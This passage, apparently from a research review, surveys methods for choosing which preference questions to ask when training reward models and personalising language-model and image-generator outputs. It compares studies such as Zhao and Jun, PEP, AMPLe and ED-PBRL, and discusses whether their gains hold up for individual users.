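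Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. The main term in their method's bound matches it up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the strongest preference. By their formula, part of this constant is about 2.6 if people choose the better response at most 95% of the time, and about 18 if that figure is 99.3%. The full bound has other terms, including one for a warm-up phase. The method also repeats all its main questions at the end, because the proof requires data that doesn't depend on earlier answers. The guarantee assumes that the response model is correct and that no pair is exactly tied, so it doesn't cover the nuisance parameters and wrong models discussed earlier.

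The experiments compared the new methods with random selection and four other rules, including D-optimal design and picking the pair of responses with the closest predicted scores. On Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses, the greedy method predicted held-out preferences better than all five, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while picking the closest pair started slowly and caught up. The experiments trained only a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, so the result may not carry over to training a whole network.

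Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. A different language model generated these responses, and two independent reward models scored the picks. The greedy method did better than every alternative on average, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. The percentages reported for this test compare gains over picking a response at random. If random picks score 10, an alternative's picks score 11 and the greedy method's picks score 11.2, the reported improvement is 20%, even though the greedy method's score is less than 2% higher than the alternative's.

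The second method outperformed all five alternatives on synthetic data. The test counted how many preferences the learner could be confident about, which is close to what the method is designed to maximise. It also used a practical variant of the method that the proof doesn't cover.

### Does a better reward model make a better language model?

Zhao and Jun leave this question open, and two other studies suggest that the answer isn't simple. For *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues collected responses from 30 language models to each prompt and compared ways of choosing which two to label. Their best methods picked pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. On average, language models trained on those pairs did better than models trained on the pairs the learner was most uncertain about. The new methods matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of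 the data.

Choosing clear contrasts serves a different goal from Zhao and Jun's advice to focus on close calls. A close call helps a reward model learn which response is better, while a clear contrast may give a language model a better example to learn from. Melikidze and colleagues build on an earlier hypothesis that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than their absolute quality. Their labels came from a language model, which may judge close calls differently from people.

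In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which comparisons to ask about. They studied online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between its own latest responses without a separate reward model. Their selection rule first picked the prompts that left the model most uncertain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the score that DPO implicitly gives each response. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach it well. They tested only this one rule, which doesn't calculate EIG, so the result is stronger evidence that random selection is a hard baseline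 to beat than that information-based questions don't help.

In the same experiments, preference training sometimes did harm. With a weak judge, some models beat their starting versions in over 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Selecting pairs helped to prevent this in one case, when the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to be harmless. Benchmark accuracy hardly changed with selected pairs, whereas random pairs lowered it by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed.

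### Five questions for one user

In 2024, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* proposed combining a language model with Bayesian experimental design to learn preferences in conversations with individual users. The language model suggests which features of the options might matter, experimental design picks the most informative question about them, and the language model puts that question into words. In user studies, this worked better than existing methods that relied on a language model or on experimental design. Several later studies have used simulated users instead of people, which makes large experiments easier to run but leaves out most of the problems of human answers.

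One of these is the work by Bose and colleagues, whose simulated users each cared about only a few of a task's many criteria. Their system, PEP, works in four steps:

1. From complete records of other users' preferences, it learns which preferences tend to go together.
2. It asks about the criterion whose answer should provide the most information about the user's whole profile.
3. After five answers, it predicts the user's preferences on every criterion, including those it never asked about.
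4. A language model, GPT-4.1, writes a response to fit the predicted profile.

For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, the system infers that they may want formal definitions and asks about those next. The system instead asked about the criterion with the least predictable answer on datasets where that had worked better in validation.

The tests covered medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning, with 100 problems per domain and 50 simulated users per problem. A fifth of the problems were held out for testing. The table shows how well the final responses fitted each user's preferences, from 0 for a generic response to 100 for a response written with full knowledge of those preferences.

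| Domain | Language model told to ask informative questions | Questioner trained by reinforcement learning | No questions, average preferences | PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 22.3 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 29.1 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 31.4 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 18.2 | 55.2 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Average | 25.3 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 80.8 |

In the paper's main comparison, choosing questions by expected information gain scored 80.8 and reinforcement learning scored 68.5. But a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 75.5, so five well-chosen questions added about 5 points. The questioner trained by reinforcement learning did worse than asking nothing in three of the four domains, although it had learned from the same preference records. The untrained language model did worse in all four, partly because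 it had no records of other users. Both questioners used an 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models might ask better questions.

Most of PEP's advantage comes from knowing how preferences correlate, and choosing the questions adds little. After five questions, PEP had closed 24% of the gap between assuming average preferences and knowing the user's preferences fully, while a version that asked random questions had closed 21%. If that gap is the average one in the table, choosing the questions added less than 1 point out of 100. The simulated users reported their preferences accurately, so these tests didn't cover distorted answers.

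### A good question can't fix a bad update

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2025) separates the choice of question from the interpretation of the answer. Its method, AMPLe, assumes that a user gives a weight to each attribute of a response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and that the weights add up to 1. The learner estimates these weights from the user's comparisons of pairs of responses.

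AMPLe assumes that people answer wrongly at a constant rate γ. If γ is 0.2, the learner multiplies the probability of every set of weights that agrees with the answer by 0.8 and that of every other set by 0.2, then rescales. It picks the pair of responses for which it considers both answers equally likely. Volume removal is based on the same idea and can favour questions nobody can answer. With a constant error rate, this rule makes the same choice as EIG, because every set of weights leaves the same uncertainty about every answer. However, AMPLe can still favour unanswerable questions, because its response model treats a pair of nearly identical responses as no harder to judge than any other.

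Oh, Lee and Ok chose this update because the usual one, based on the logistic model, can be biased. They prove that with random questions, the usual update isn't guaranteed to find the true weights, however many answers it gets. A likely reason is that the weights must add up to 1. If someone answers more consistently than the model assumes, the update can't fit those answers by scaling up all the weights, so it shifts them towards an extreme, such as putting all the weight on helpfulness.

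The experiments combined each of two ways of choosing questions with each of two ways of updating. The table shows how often the simulated user preferred the final response from the first method.

| First method | Second method | First method wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions, new update | Random questions, new update | 75.7% |
| Chosen questions, usual update | Random questions, usual update | 47.6% |
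| Random questions, new update | Chosen questions, usual update | 60.6% |

Choosing questions helped a great deal when the learner used the new update, but not at all when it used the usual one. A learner with the new update and random questions also did better than one with the usual update and chosen questions. This fits the earlier results on wrong response models, where choosing questions carefully couldn't make up for misinterpreting the answers.

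The main tests used one set of true weights for each of three tasks and averaged the results over five runs. A further test covered a wide range of weights for one task. The simulated users made mistakes (on 10–20% of comparisons in some tests), but their weights never changed. The win rates also count a slightly better response the same as a much better one.

### Choosing all the questions in advance

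*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) applies experimental design to image generators. The user repeatedly picks a favourite from four images, and the learner estimates which visual features the user likes. The standard version of the method, ED-PBRL, plans all its questions before the user answers any.

The method chooses questions by maximising Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the answers depend on the user's preferences. The value of this information depends on those preferences, which are still unknown, so the method assumes that each image has a one in four chance of being picked. There are too many possible sets of image descriptions to search, so the method instead optimises how often each word appears at each position in a description. With a fixed vocabulary,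 this problem has a single best value that standard methods can find.

In one set of tests, simulated users followed a known formula for a style, such as "sunny". In another, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user and picked the image that best matched one of ten styles, including watercolour, cyberpunk and medieval. The learner then predicted 60 new choices for each style and was right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With less training data, its accuracy stayed about the same, while that of a learner using random questions fell.

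Even the shortest version of the GPT-4.1-mini test needed 60 choices, which is a lot for someone who wants a picture. A language model told to look for "watercolour" also has a clearer and steadier preference than most people. The result shows that planning the questions can make efficient use of the answers when the preference is simple and stable.

### What language models choose to ask

All these systems calculate a score outside the language model. A simpler option is to let the language model choose the question. The model could also estimate EIG from its own predictions, but the estimate has to match how its uncertainty actually changes after it receives the answer, which *BED-LLM* (2025) describes as hard to ensure. If the two don't match, the learner may choose a question for an expected gain in information that doesn't occur.

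In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) argue that information gain is the wrong goal for an open-ended interview. A job candidate's answers to "Would you relocate?" and "Do you prefer coffee to tea?" can each yield 1 bit, but a recruiter cares far more about the first. They studied which information 11 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, prioritize.

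Each model judged 142 arguments on controversial topics against 71 possible interview topics. Their judgments often differed, and most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. De Lima and Yang then simulated interviews of 100 steps. At each step, a model scored seven views the respondent might hold, and the next question was about the view with the highest score. Interviews covered an average of 23 to 45 topics, depending on the model, compared with 33 for random choices. Two assistants with the same instructions could therefore learn quite different things about the same person.

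The models also repeated themselves unless the instructions discouraged it. Without a record of the interview, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B gave an average score of 0.82 to views similar to ones the respondent had already confirmed. With the record, the score was 0.89, but it fell to 0.26 when the instructions also said that repeated information is less valuable. The 7-billion-parameter version did not follow that instruction. A learner that calculates EIG doesn't need it, because a question automatically scores low once the learner can confidently predict the answer.

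The simulated respondent confirmed each view with a probability of 0.5, regardless of what the view was. This isolates the models' choices from the respondent's behaviour, but it leaves no real preferences to discover. The study therefore shows that the choice of model affects what an assistant asks, but it can't show which model learns most about a user.

### Was anyone worse off than with no questions?

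An average gain can hide losses for some users. PEP's 5-point gain over average preferences could mean that every user gained 5 points, or that three quarters of them gained 8 and the rest lost 4.

| Study | What was new in the test? | Comparison with no questions or labels | Did anyone end up worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | News articles instead of Reddit posts | None | Not measured |
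| Zhao and Jun | New prompts, responses from another model | Average score of a randomly picked response | Not reported for individual prompts |
| Melikidze and colleagues | New tasks | Base model, average scores | Not reported for individual users |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | General benchmarks | Model before preference training | Yes, some models lost general ability |
| Bose and colleagues | New problems in the same domains | Average preferences | Yes on average for two rival methods, not reported for individual PEP users |
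| Oh, Lee and Ok | Varied requests, but the same fixed weights | None | Not measured |
| Schacht and colleagues | New images in the same style | Random guessing | Not measured |
| De Lima and Yang | No transfer test | None | Not measured |

The most direct evidence about losses for individual users is the earlier finding from *PrefDisco* (2025), the benchmark that Bose and colleagues used. Across 21 leading models and 10 tasks, 29% of attempts at personalisation fitted the user worse than a generic response. The generic responses didn't serve individual users well either, so simply not asking questions wouldn't solve the problem. The models had no dedicated method for choosing questions, and a method like PEP might do better.

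A response can also fit someone's preferences and still leave them worse off. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) found that telling a model about a user's preferences sometimes disrupts its reasoning and leads to a factually wrong answer. If a patient asks for plain language and gets a plain but wrong answer, that answer would still count as a success if judged only on preferences.

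Bose and colleagues evaluated responses with and without questions on the same benchmark, so they could probably count the simulated users whose scores fell with PEP's questions without running a new experiment. They would need to compare the two scores for each user.
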